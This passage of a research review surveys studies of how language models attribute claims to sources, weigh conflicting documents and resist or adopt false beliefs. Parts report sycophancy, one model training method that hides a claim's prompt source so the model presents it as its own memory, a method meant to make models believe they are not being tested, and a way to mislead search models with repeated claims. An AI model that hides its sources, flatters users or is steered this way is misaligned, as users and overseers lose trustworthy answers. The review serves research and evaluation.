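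That comparison alone doesn't prove that fact-checking causes the errors, so Nguyen and Salim also changed the instructions. The table shows how often the models acknowledged false beliefs that the user expressed with "believe", "think", "suppose" or "am certain".

| Instruction | Accuracy on false beliefs |
|---|---|
| None | 48.3% |
| Check the facts | 37.2% |
| You may check the facts | 56.8% |
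| Don't check the facts | 80.7% |

Most of the failures therefore come from models answering a different question from the one asked. This makes KaBLE's scores weaker evidence against belief tracking than they appear, although models still got about one in five false beliefs wrong after an explicit instruction. Nguyen and Salim didn't test closed frontier models, which may do better.

The wording also mattered a lot. With "believe", models were 28 points more accurate on true claims than on false ones. With "vaguely remember" the gap was 50 points, and with "seriously doubt" it reversed, to −14. Among the five largest models, "I am 80% confident" caused little trouble, but "I am 100% confident" reduced accuracy on false claims by 18 to 48 points. Perhaps complete certainty sounds more like a claim about the world, which invites a correction. This can't fully explain the results, since "vaguely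 remember" had an even worse effect.

The gap between the user and third parties may have a similar cause. Developers train assistants to correct users' mistakes, and there is less reason to correct someone who isn't in the conversation. If this trained habit causes the gap, the gap is weak evidence of how well the model represents each person's beliefs. None of these studies tested this explanation directly.

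### Saying something without believing it

To track who believes what, a model also has to detect when people say things they don't believe, as an actor, a student reading from a worksheet or a biographer quoting a rival might.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested this with Moore's paradox. The philosopher G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to assert "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", although both halves could be true. The usual explanation is that asserting something presents the speaker as believing it, and the second half denies that belief.

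The study tested 12 models, 11 with open weights plus Claude Haiku 5.5, on 200 such sentences about matters like whether a side gate is closed. Most models, like people, ranked these sentences as less sensible than ordinary sentences but more sensible than outright contradictions. Rewording the sentences didn't generally make the models more accepting of them, so the models hadn't just memorised particular wording.

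In one situation, a character called Robin reads "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and then adds that she doesn't believe it. Models accepted the sentence more often when Robin was reading, by 53 percentage points with step-by-step reasoning and 40 points without it. For ordinary sentences, the same setting raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. So the models distinguish the words someone says from the claims that person makes.

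Zheng and colleagues then asked whether this judgement comes from reasoning about Robin. They described 12 situations, each with a different mix of evidence and belief, and asked each model which sentences Robin might say in each. Separately, they gave the model a sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in. A model that reasons about the speaker should give matching answers to the two questions.

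Models' predictions of what a speaker would say often didn't match their explanations of what a speaker had said. Suppose Robin has seen engineering evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes it isn't. Most models judged that Robin would never say "It's safe, but I don't believe that" and would just say that it isn't safe. But when many of the same models read that paradoxical sentence, they named Robin's situation as a possible explanation. When models used reasoning, they later accepted as explanations 27% to 58% of the situations where they had ruled the sentence out, depending on the model family. Without reasoning, they accepted 2% to 34%.

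The researchers conclude that models recall a rule about such sentences. In some tests, over 89% of the reasoning traces from Haiku and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name. This is some evidence of recall, but traces don't always reflect how a model reached its answer. The mismatch may also come partly from the questions. If Robin did say something nobody would normally say, a sensible listener has to find some explanation, even an unlikely one.

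### The model as one of the speakers

In a long conversation, one of the sources is the model itself. If it mistakes its own guess for something the user said, it may then treat the guess as established. Psychologists call people's ability to tell their own ideas from what others told them "reality monitoring". *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapts a test of this ability for six Gemma and Llama models.

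The models worked through pairs of words. In some pairs, the researchers supplied both words and the model had to repeat the second. In others, the model had to come up with the second word itself. The model then had to identify where each second word had come from.

When the question came right away, every model scored 100% on its own words. On supplied words, Llama 3.3 70B scored 94% or 100%, depending on the format, while Gemma 3 12B scored as low as 48%. Many of the errors came after the model had miscopied the supplied word.

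In the second experiment, the models went through 10 or 20 pairs before answering any questions about sources. Without feedback, they correctly identified 76% of supplied words but only 38% of their own. Since they attributed the other 62% of their own words to the researchers, their score on supplied words mostly reflects a bias towards answering "supplied", not good memory. By a standard measure that corrects for such bias, most of the models could barely distinguish the two kinds of word. Only Llama 3.3 70B could do so fairly well.

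Telling the models whether each answer was right brought both figures to about 57% on average. But Gemma 3 12B started giving systematically reversed answers, which requires having some information about the source and applying the wrong rule to it.

This test is harder than asking who said something, because the models had to repeat the supplied words. Both kinds of word therefore appeared in the models' replies, and only the supplied ones had appeared earlier in the researchers' messages. Some models may also no longer have had the original pairs in their context, because Ranjan and colleagues used the default context length of Ollama, the software that ran the models, and Ollama can drop the oldest part of a conversation that grows too long. The models are well behind the current frontier, too. Still, these results are a reason not to assume that a model that tracks sources over two sentences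 will do so over forty turns.

### From a short story to a long text

The lookback results come from stories with two characters. Prakash and colleagues found that their three models could also handle three characters who couldn't see each other, and Qwen2.5-14B used the same mechanism as with two. But when some of the three characters could see others, none of the models was consistently right.

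Ordering IDs also work less well in longer lists. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters lists of facts such as "Pete loves jam" and "Ann loves pie", then asked who loved what. They patched activations so that position in the list pointed to one answer and other cues pointed to different ones. In lists of 20, position controlled the answer at the beginning and end. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and many of the remaining answers came from nearby positions.

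The models could make up for this by searching for the entry that contained the name in the question or by following a direct pointer to the answer. A formula combining all three methods had 95% agreement with the models' next-token probabilities, and it still worked when the researchers put unrelated text between the facts.

This is fairly encouraging for long texts in which every claim has a name attached, because a model that can search for a witness's name doesn't have to remember that the witness was the eleventh. It is less encouraging for novels and transcripts, where a speaker may be "he" for several pages, or may report what someone else said. If a model made a mistake there, it would probably attribute the claim to a neighbouring speaker, and the mistake would be hard to notice because the claim does appear in the text.

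Tools for monitoring this may not work across different kinds of text either. Prakash and colleagues found preliminary evidence of the same lookbacks in the more natural stories about characters like Noor, but the labels occupied different directions in the activations. A researcher who had learned to read the labels in the restaurant stories couldn't simply reuse those directions.

A lookback also needs an earlier token to refer to, so it can't help with biographies that were only in the training data. A model could keep Bob's and Carla's beliefs separate and still have merged the claims of the two biographers. If both biographies were pasted into the prompt, the model could use lookbacks, but the biographers contradict each other about one birthplace, and Bob and Carla never contradict each other.

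## What happens when someone in the prompt contradicts what the model has learned?

Suppose a model learned in training that the woman was born in Tokyo, and a user pastes in the biography that gives her birthplace as Toronto. In 2021, Shayne Longpre and colleagues found that models often stick to the memorised answer in such cases. In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues found that models are more likely to follow the prompt when it makes a coherent case for the other answer.

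A model that answers Toronto may just be going along with the prompt without believing the answer. If so, it might give up the answer as soon as someone questions it.

### Memory heads and context heads

One proposal is that attention heads determine which answer the model gives, with some ("memory heads") promoting the answer stored in the weights and others ("context heads") promoting the answer in the prompt. If each head did only one of these things, a developer could make a model resist false claims in the prompt by switching off its context heads.

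Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, found that the same attention head can support the model's learned answer with one prompt and the prompt's answer with another. They asked the small model Gemma-2B for the capitals of countries, using prompts that either named the wrong capital in a single sentence or gave a whole paragraph of invented evidence for it. They then removed heads one at a time. With the single sentence, removing one head raised the probability of the prompt's answer by 0.13, so that head had been supporting the learned answer. With the paragraph, removing the same head lowered that probability by 0.17, so it had been supporting the prompt's answer. Two of the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the prompt's answer in the single-sentence test reversed in this way.

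This is probably because each head works on the output of earlier layers, which changes with the prompt. It is also hard to combine interventions, because removing one head changes the input to later ones. With the misleading paragraph, the right capital had a probability of 0.03. Removing the head with the largest effect raised this to 0.12 and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

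Li, Chen and Tong avoided the problem by running the model twice. They saved the outputs of a few selected heads from the first run, then added scaled copies of them during the second. In most of their tests, this almost completely reversed the models' tendency to follow the false paragraph. So a model can follow a false prompt even when its memorised answer is still recoverable.

Which answer a model gives also depends on details unrelated to the evidence. The prompts in *Memory vs. Context?* made claims such as that the capital of Poland is London, then asked for the capital. Replacing the bare claim with a coherent passage made the prompt's answer more likely in all 31 models. But in Pythia-2.8B, inserting an unrelated passage about plant cells between the claim and the question also raised the rate of answers matching the claim, from 29% to 93%. The same passage lowered that rate in some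 other models. Rewording the question changed the rate at which Qwen3-14B gave the memorised answer by 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the largest such change as 80.

Larger models generally gave the memorised answer more often, partly because the smallest ones had never learned some of the facts. Post-training had no consistent effect. It raised the rate of memorised answers by 21 points in Ministral-3 Instruct and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3. It therefore makes little sense to say that models in general favour either their memory or the prompt.

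### The same claim from different people

*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) proposes that sycophancy, such as agreeing with a user's false belief, happens when a model gives the user's opinion more weight than it deserves. Models revise their answers when the prompt contains new information, and a user's opinion is information too. Researchers usually attribute sycophancy instead to training that rewards models for pleasing people.

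Researchers gave multiple-choice questions to four models: Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra). They used only questions that the model answered correctly on its own, and added a sentence to each one endorsing a particular wrong option. They kept the option fixed and varied the source of the endorsement: the user, a friend of the user, a professor, a textbook, several independent sources or a lookup tool.

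The apparently credible sources changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The user was still more persuasive than the friend, so whether the claim is the user's own matters somewhat. Results from the lookup tool were especially persuasive, but most models responded almost as strongly when the user merely reported what the tool had returned. In another test, a professor endorsed one wrong option and the user endorsed a different one. When models changed their answers, they chose the professor's option more often than the user's, often by a large margin.

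A model might still agree with users to please them. To check, the researchers told the models either that the user would see the answer or that only a private grader would. The user's false belief shifted answers by about the same amount in both conditions, and separate checks confirmed that the models had understood who would see the answer. This counts against flattery that depends on an audience, but it doesn't rule out a trained habit of agreeing even when the user isn't watching.

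Shapira and colleagues then looked for shared machinery inside two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. For each weight *w*, they estimated how much setting it to zero would change the loss ℓ on sycophantic answers:

change in loss ≈ −*w* × ∂ℓ/∂*w*

A large positive value means removing that weight would make the model less likely to give those answers. The researchers excluded weights that mattered for ordinary answers, then zeroed the 1,000 highest-ranked of the rest, out of billions. Sycophancy fell, and performance on unrelated tasks hardly changed. But the models also became less responsive to experts, textbooks and tools, even when those sources were right.

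The researchers had not used claims from such sources to choose the weights. When they chose 1,000 weights using only claims from credible sources, about a third were the same as before. By comparison, repeating the original selection with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours seem to depend only partly on the same weights.

A model can get a good score on a sycophancy test by rarely changing its answer. In a test where half of the suggestions were correct, Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a credible source's suggestion 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. A model that paid close attention to sources should have a wide gap between its two rates. Opus 5's gap was only 6 points, so its low sycophancy score mostly reflects how rarely it changes its answer, regardless of who makes the suggestion.

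### A source that is right 20% of the time

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (Ravikiran and Vohra, 2026) tested whether models use that information, with 5,000 questions in English and four Indian languages. The models had to answer without reasoning first. The table shows how often they switched from a correct answer to the wrong option the source had chosen.

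| Source of the wrong answer | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemma-4-31B | GPT-5.4 | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A source that is right 20% of the time | 2.6% | 1.3% | 7.4% | 27.3% |
| A source that is right 50% of the time | 2.1% | 8.8% | 7.0% | 28.2% |
| A source that is right 90% of the time | 20.3% | 58.6% | 9.6% | 25.9% |
| A subject expert | 37.0% | 66.0% | 17.0% | 37.0% |
| Most people who saw the question | 12.9% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 20.4% |

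Gemma's pattern is the closest to what Bayes' rule implies, even though its 58.6% may look like the worst result. Suppose a question has ten options, and a model gives 70% to its own answer and about 3.3% to each of the others. A source that is right 90% of the time picks one of those others. If the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong options, it is 0.9 / (0.1 / 9) = 81 times as likely to pick that option when the option is right as when the model's answer is right. The source's option then becomes almost four times as probable as the model's answer, so the model should switch. For a source that is right half the time, the factor is only 9, and the model should keep its answer.

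The models in this study answered only 43% to 59% of the questions correctly on their own, so deferring to a source with a record of 90% accuracy would often have been sensible. Ravikiran and Vohra therefore don't claim that the models deferred too much.

Qwen switched to the source's answer far more often than GPT-5.4 did, but neither made much use of the source's stated accuracy. Qwen followed a source described as usually wrong as readily as one described as usually right. GPT-5.4 rarely switched in any condition, and some of its switches may have been ordinary instability, since the researchers didn't report how often models switched to the same wrong option after an irrelevant sentence. The newer models that Shapira and colleagues tested did follow a source more often as its stated accuracy rose.

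### How the speaker puts it

Wording can indicate how committed a speaker is to a claim. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, worded each of 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and compared how the wordings affected 16 models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. For example, they counted a model as accepting the claim that London is the capital of France only if it answered yes to a question about London and no to one about Paris.

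The most persuasive forms included commands such as "Remember that London is the capital of France", appeals to authority, formal language, emotional appeals and sentences addressed to a small child. The least persuasive included hedged claims, questions, counterfactuals and reports of someone else's belief, such as "My brother believes the capital of France is London." Larger models usually accepted fewer of the false claims.

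The weak effect of the brother's belief suggests that models distinguish a claim the speaker makes from one the speaker only reports. But "Suppose London is the capital of France" was also among the more persuasive forms, and a model that says yes after reading it may be accepting the claim only for the sake of argument. "Remember that" can also work as an instruction about how to answer. So a yes in this test could mean that the model believes the claim or that it is doing what the prompt asks.

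### Does the belief move, or only the answer?

Users who push back on a model's answer usually challenge it and offer an alternative at the same time. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. After Qwen2.5-7B answered 200 trivia questions, the user replied in one of several ways.

| The user's reply | Wrong answers that became right | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Asks again | 0 | 5 |
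| Says the answer is correct | 2 | 8 |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Says the answer is wrong, states the right one | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Says the answer is wrong, states a wrong one | 0 | 30 |

Challenging the model without offering an alternative answer made it change many right answers but fixed few wrong ones. Stating an answer moved the model towards that answer, and adding "you are wrong" made little difference when the stated answer was right. When the stated answer was wrong, the model was more likely to adopt it without "you are wrong" than with it. Of 81 wrong answers that remained after one request to try again, starting a new chat fixed none, while giving the right answer fixed 75% to 95%, depending on the wording.

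When models adopted the right answer, they often copied the user's exact words, so perhaps only the answer had changed. Tran therefore compared four measures of a model's confidence: its stated confidence, the probability it assigns to the words of its answer, a probe trained to separate right from wrong first answers, and P(True), the probability it assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

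The signals changed in different ways. When the user just asked again, no wrong answer became right, but Qwen's stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, the probability of its wording rose by 0.14, and P(True) barely changed. The probe's score rose both when the model kept a wrong answer and when it switched to the right one, so it seemed to follow whichever answer the model gave. On questions not used to train the probe, this pattern held for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B but not for four other models.

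Qwen gave up 30 right answers when the user called them wrong and offered a false alternative. It then gave the user's answer, but when asked whether that answer was true, it assigned "true" a low probability. This probability, P(True), was about 0.85 lower than it had been for Qwen's original answers to these questions. Across all the questions, P(True) separated right from wrong answers about as well after the user's challenge as before. In these 30 cases, Qwen changed its answer without changing its assessment of what was true, although this is a small number of switches in one small model.

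Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, studied models as they reasoned their way to an answer. They gave Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B prompts such as one in which Encyclopaedia Britannica says that Fiat makes the Infiniti QX, which Nissan actually makes. They took activations from many points in the model's reasoning and inserted each one in place of "x" in a separate run on the sentence "Sure, I'll tell you about x". They then checked whether the model went on to mention Nissan or Fiat.

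The share of activations that produce an answer measures how dominant that answer is. The score is the share for the memorised answer minus the share for the prompt's answer, so it is positive when memory dominates. The table gives the median scores.

| What the prompt adds | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention of the false answer | 0.34 | 0.49 |
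| The false claim, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim, from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim, with an instruction to trust the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

The claim evidently affected more than the last word of the answer. In Gemma, the false answer came to dominate the reasoning, while in Llama the memorised answer stayed ahead. The encyclopedia had a stronger effect than the Reddit post in both models, so information about the source influenced the computation well before the final answer. When the researchers amplified the losing answer's activations, the final scores moved towards that answer by any amount in 67% to 85% of cases, compared with 50% expected by chance.

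Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues call these representations beliefs because they guide what the model does next, whether or not it treats them as true. This is a looser standard than requiring the model to represent a claim the way it represents true statements. Averaging over the whole response reduces the effect of brief mentions, but a model that spent several sentences doubting the claim about Fiat would also produce many activations related to Fiat.

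### Training a model to stop citing the prompt

When ordinary models follow a false claim in the prompt, they usually still say where it came from. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train models to stop doing this. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to believe something false, for example that it isn't being tested, and synthetic document finetuning requires a new round of training for each set of claims. Sutradhar and Roger wanted a single model that would believe whatever they put inside a special tag in its prompt.

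The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts and, for each one, up to several hundred documents that treated it as true. Each training example began with a fact inside the tag, followed by one of its documents. For instance, the tag might contain the claim that Jupiter's Great Red Spot has disappeared, and the document might be a blog post mourning its loss. The training loss covered only the document, so the model learned to write as if the tagged fact were true. The researchers also mixed in ordinary conversations in which the tag was empty, absent or irrelevant.

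The researchers tested the model by putting new false facts in the tag. They defined a response as showing belief if it acts on the fact and never names the prompt as the source, even in its reasoning. Ordinary Qwen3-8B almost never met this standard, because it nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with a tagged fact. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 for the ordinary model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after 10,000. The paper is unclear about whether the last two figures include answers that cite the prompt. A separate count that excludes such answers gives about 0.54 after 100 facts and 0.76 after 4,000.

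In one test, a tag in the prompt stated that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995, and the user asked how old the company was. The trained model's reasoning included the words "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995", presenting a claim from a few lines earlier as something it had long known. The trained model still held to such false claims after two rebuttals in 47% of conversations, compared with 0.6% for the ordinary model.

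The models sometimes still attributed facts to the prompt after training. The larger Qwen3.6-27B acted on about 90% of the facts, but it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. Qwen3-8B still cited the prompt fairly often on practical tasks such as debugging code. Sutradhar and Roger reduced these citations with reinforcement learning, rewarding the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag.

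### Checking for signs of disbelief

With that reward, a model can learn not to mention its source without coming to believe anything, so Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens to look for signs of disbelief inside the model. This refinement of the logit lens approximates the effect of the remaining layers with a linear map, instead of skipping them, before converting an activation into words. They counted how many of the ten top-ranked words were ones like "false", "wrong" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese.

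In the ordinary model, this count averaged 0.534 just after a false fact and 0.007 just after a true one, so the model distinguished the two. In the model trained on tagged facts, the counts were 0.013 and 0.010, respectively. In a model taught one false fact through ordinary synthetic document finetuning, the count was 0.006 for that fact but 0.324 for other false facts.

The low counts fit with belief, but they could also mean that the model had stopped checking. Training also lowered the count for false statements that appeared in the system prompt without the tag, from 1.74 to between 0.31 and 0.34. Refitting the lens to each trained model didn't change the results, so the lens probably hadn't stopped working. If the count measured depth of belief, one might expect it to be related to which facts the model would defend under challenge. There was no such relationship before reinforcement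 learning, but there was a moderate one afterward, when the model gave up facts more often if the count was higher.

Sutradhar and Roger warn that training against their main measure makes that measure harder to trust. They also don't claim that the model believes facts about its own situation. In an early trial with the 27-billion-parameter model, stating in the tag that a test scenario was real didn't clearly change how the model behaved in it.

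### Did the answer come from the prompt or from memory?

A more direct check would be to identify which source the model used from its activations. Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, trained probes to do this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built their examples from Wikipedia passages so that only one source could supply the answer. If a model already knew a name, they removed it from the passage so the model had to recall it, and otherwise they left it in for the model to read.

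The probes scored up to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages scored about 0.67, so the wording revealed some, but not most, of the answer. The probes also worked on two other sets of questions without retraining. When the right answer appeared in an unrelated passage, a linear probe's score fell to 0.72 and a more flexible probe did little better than chance.

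When a model had learned the answer and the passage also contained it, the probe classified 87% of answers as coming from the passage. So models may take an answer from the prompt even when they could have recalled it. Models also made more errors when they used the wrong source, especially when they relied on an irrelevant passage for something they had already learned.

The probe can identify the prompt as the source of a claim, but not which person in the prompt made it, and it doesn't show whether the model uses this information. The probe could still help interpret the answer about Apple. If it classified "I remember that Apple was founded in 1995" as coming from the prompt, the model would have retained a trace of the source even though its answer presents the fact as a memory. If it classified the statement as memory, the training would have changed more than how the model's answers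 describe their sources. Researchers would first need to test the probe on the retrained model, since finetuning may change the activations it reads.

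## When documents in the prompt disagree, which one does the model follow?

If a user pastes both biographies into the prompt, the model doesn't need to have learned anything about the woman. It can follow one author or report what both wrote.

### A registry against a username

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested whether the type of source affects which document a model follows. They used facts about invented people, buildings and companies, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies, newspapers, private individuals and social media users, so that no source had a reputation beyond that of its type.

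A typical prompt has two tables about a woman called Sarah Kim, listing details such as her job, height and eye colour. One, from the Civil Registry of Silverbine Heights, gives her date of birth as 14 August 1987. The other, from a social media user, is identical except that it gives 15 October 1986. The prompt then asks when she was born, and the model has to pick one of the two dates without reasoning first.

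The researchers measured how much naming the sources changed the answer:

shift = P(registry's date | sources named) − P(registry's date | no sources named)

If a model gives the registry's date a probability of 50% without the names and 60% with them, the shift is 10 percentage points. Many models favour either the first table or the second because of its position, so the researchers used both orders every time.

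Researchers tested 13 open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on 7,440 pairs of tables. Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Eleven of the 13 favoured both government agencies and newspapers over both private individuals and social media users. Overall, government agencies ranked first, then newspapers, then private individuals and social media users, and this ranking stayed the same when the researchers reworded the instructions.

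Models also favoured newspapers with a large circulation and accounts with many followers. This preference disappeared when the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, so the models weren't just reacting to a big number.

So these models use information about sources, presumably because they learned in training which types to trust. But the effect can be small. In Gemma-3-4B, naming the sources shifted the answer by 29.6 points when information from a government agency conflicted with a table that had no source, but by only 3.4 points when it conflicted with information from a social media user.

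### Counting copies instead of sources

Schuster and colleagues then gave the social media side more support in three ways. They added a separate table from a second user who agreed with the first, listed both users as the sources of a single table, or repeated the first user's table with the same username.

| Support for the social media date | Different users | Copies of the table | Average change in the shift | Side the models favoured |
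|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two users, two tables | 2 | 2 | 33.9 points | Social media |
| Two users, one table | 2 | 1 | 6.2 points | Government |
| One user, same table twice | 1 | 2 | 30.0 points | Social media |

The number of copies made a big difference, and the number of users made very little.

A model that tracked sources would do the opposite. Suppose the registry is right 80% of the time, each user is right 70% of the time, and only two dates are possible. If the registry and one user disagree, the probability that the registry is right is (0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7), or about 63%. If a second user independently agrees with the first, this falls to about 42%, so switching to the users' date is reasonable. But if the same user's table appears twice, the second copy only repeats what that user already claimed, so the probability should stay at 63%.

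The models switched anyway, so they counted one user as two. The username was in the prompt both times, so they had enough information to tell that it was the same person. They also made the reverse mistake. When two users were named at the top of one table, the models stayed with the registry, even though this is as much evidence as two users with a table each. This looks like pooling, with a tally of how often each date appears, but the names still had some effect, because repetition had an even stronger effect when neither side had a named source.

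Telling the models to assess the sources' credibility and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but it restored the original ranking only in the largest Llama model.

Training worked better. Schuster and colleagues finetuned Gemma-3-4B to answer prompts containing a repeated table the way the original model answered them without the repetition. Combined with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition from 33.2 points to 7.2 when a government agency and a social media user disagreed. The only sources in the training examples were newspapers and private individuals, so the model had learned something more general than which specific sources to discount.

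In this experiment, a developer could delete the duplicate table. Duplicates are harder to remove on the web, where copies of a claim differ in wording and often don't include their source. Someone who wants to mislead a model that searches the web could exploit this by publishing the same claim many times.

### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, used documents that differed in style as well as source. They had GPT-4o write about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters in imitation of Encyclopaedia Britannica, the New York Times, Wikipedia, Reddit, 4chan, a fan fiction website and rambling texts of unknown origin. In one pair, an encyclopedia entry gives a disability institute's annual budget as $11 billion, while a character in a short story vaguely remembers reading that it was $9.5 billion.

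Every document came with a web address, and the model had instructions to ignore untrustworthy sources. There were three tasks. In the first, the only relevant document was dubious, so the model was supposed to say that it didn't know. In the second, a reliable document and a dubious one gave different answers. In the third, the model had to write a factual summary from a reliable document and a dubious one, leaving out any claim found only in the dubious one. The table gives the error rates when the dubious document was fan fiction.

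| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o4-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan fiction alone | 99.8% | 71.3% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| Fan fiction contradicts Britannica | 24.3% | 6.7% | 2.3% | 2.8% |
| Summary from Britannica and fan fiction | 29.5% | 6.7% | 33.5% | 48.7% |

The models were fairly good at choosing Britannica over fan fiction, especially the three that reason before answering (all except GPT-4o). But when nothing contradicted the fan fiction, most of them repeated it almost every time. When the prompt contained only a dubious document, the lowest error rate for any model and type of source was Gemini's 37.3% on 4chan.

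Ahdritz and Kleiman conclude that reasoning models do better on all three tasks. Their figures clearly support this only for contradictions. In the summaries, o3 used the fan fiction more often than GPT-4o did.

All the models could identify the better sources when asked, so ignorance about the sources doesn't explain the errors. In one case, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing and that it should use the document with caution, but its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that existed only in the story. By then, the programme's name had appeared in Gemini's reasoning, where it no longer had a web address next to it.

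The researchers also inserted contradictory details, such as the colour of Colin Powell's shirt, into pairs of real articles from Reuters and from unreliable websites. Gemini often answered that it didn't know. When asked to explain, it said that the documents conflicted and that the Reuters one was more trustworthy, but it still didn't give Reuters's answer.

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, found a similar gap in older models. They paired real web pages that disagreed about questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and recorded which page each model followed. How convincing a model rated a page had little to do with how often the model followed it. Models followed a page more often when it opened with a line stating that the text was about the question. Scientific references and a neutral tone didn't help and sometimes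 hurt. But the models saw each page's text without its address, so they had less information about the sources than a search assistant would have.

### What newer models do

The models in the SMeL Test are well over a year old. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* includes some newer ones, up to GPT-5, but it compares a single source with the model's own answer, not with another document. The researchers asked each of 13 models a question with a numerical answer, told it that a certain news website gave a different number, and asked again. They used 132 real websites with published reliability ratings.

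If a model took reliability into account, the more reliable of two websites should usually change its answer more. This happened 51% or 52% of the time in every model, compared with 50% by chance. GPT-5 kept a right answer 92% of the time, much more often than most of the others, but at 51% it was no better at distinguishing the sources.

The researchers also asked models to rate each website's reliability before answering again. The ratings were moderately accurate, with a correlation of 0.41 to the published ones. The models then used their ratings only partly, since the correlation between a website's rating and the size of the change was 0.46. So models respond weakly to reliability both because they don't know enough about individual websites and because they don't fully apply what they do know.

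This doesn't necessarily contradict the clear ranking in *Whose Facts Win?*, because the comparisons are very different. A government registry and a random username are obviously different types of source, even from their names alone. Two news websites are the same type, so the model has to know something about each of them to tell which is more reliable. This explanation fits Shapira and colleagues' finding that Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 tended to side with a professor over the user. Current models can probably act on broad differences between sources, but there is much less evidence that they act on finer ones.

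### The first document or the last?

Document order affects the model's response, though it shouldn't. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* tested seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on a dataset called ContextConflict. Its 5,781 samples cover the six types of conflict described at the start. Misinformation, inferential and temporal conflicts have one right answer. In granularity, perspective and ambiguity conflicts, several documents can be right, and the model has to write a summary that represents all of them fairly.

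GPT-5 correctly answered 68.0% of the temporal questions, 61.5% of the misinformation questions and 43.6% of the inferential questions, in which one document contains a flawed step of reasoning. Claude scored highest on the inferential questions, at 44.3%.

To measure how much each document contributed to a summary, the researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among members of a team. A separate small model calculates the probability of the summary given each possible subset of the documents. A document's contribution is the average amount by which adding it to a subset raises that probability.

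In Llama-3.1-8B, the first document contributed 69.0% in ambiguity conflicts, 38.4% in granularity conflicts and 35.0% in perspective conflicts. An even split would give roughly 34%, 19% and 22%, based on the average number of documents. The first document had the largest share in all seven models, and whichever document came first still had an advantage after the documents were shuffled.

The bias also appeared in the activations. The researchers ran Llama on each document separately and averaged the resulting activations to get a neutral midpoint. When they ran it on all the documents together, the activations at every layer were closer to the first document's than the midpoint was.

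This suggested a remedy. On a fifth of the samples, they calculated the average direction *u* from the combined activation to the midpoint. They then added *u* to the model's activations *h* as it answered the remaining questions:

*h* ← *h* + *u*

This did not require anyone to label the right answers. Llama's accuracy rose from 24.8% to 37.0% on inferential conflicts, from 27.5% to 35.4% on misinformation, and from 19.5% to 38.7% on temporal conflicts. Its summaries also became more balanced. GPT-OSS-20B improved less, gaining under one percentage point on temporal conflicts.

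The remedy makes a model use its documents more evenly, which isn't the same as tracking sources. Even use is right for two critics who disagree about a novel, but not for an encyclopedia and a piece of fan fiction. The method doesn't take into account who wrote each document, so it treats both cases the same way.

### Why another study found the opposite

*ConflictBank* (2024) found that larger models tend to favour later documents. It gave models two documents, one that agreed with what they had learned in training and one that contradicted it. When the contradicting document came last, Llama-2-7B kept to its learned answer 56% of the time, while Llama-2-70B did so 39% of the time.

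The tasks probably explain some of the difference. In *ConflictBank*, the model reads the documents, then a multiple-choice question, and answers immediately, so the last document is the closest to the question. In *ContextConflict*, the evidence for the bias comes mostly from summaries, and a summary that covers several documents in order may well give the first one the most space. *ConflictBank* also used different models, Llama 2 and others from that period. No experiment has varied the task and the model separately, so this is only a guess.

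There may be no general rule. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the effect of evidence order varies considerably between models and types of conflict. Qwen3-8B, for example, did better when the correct evidence came first. Reasoning models were generally less sensitive to order, and o3-mini was the most stable.

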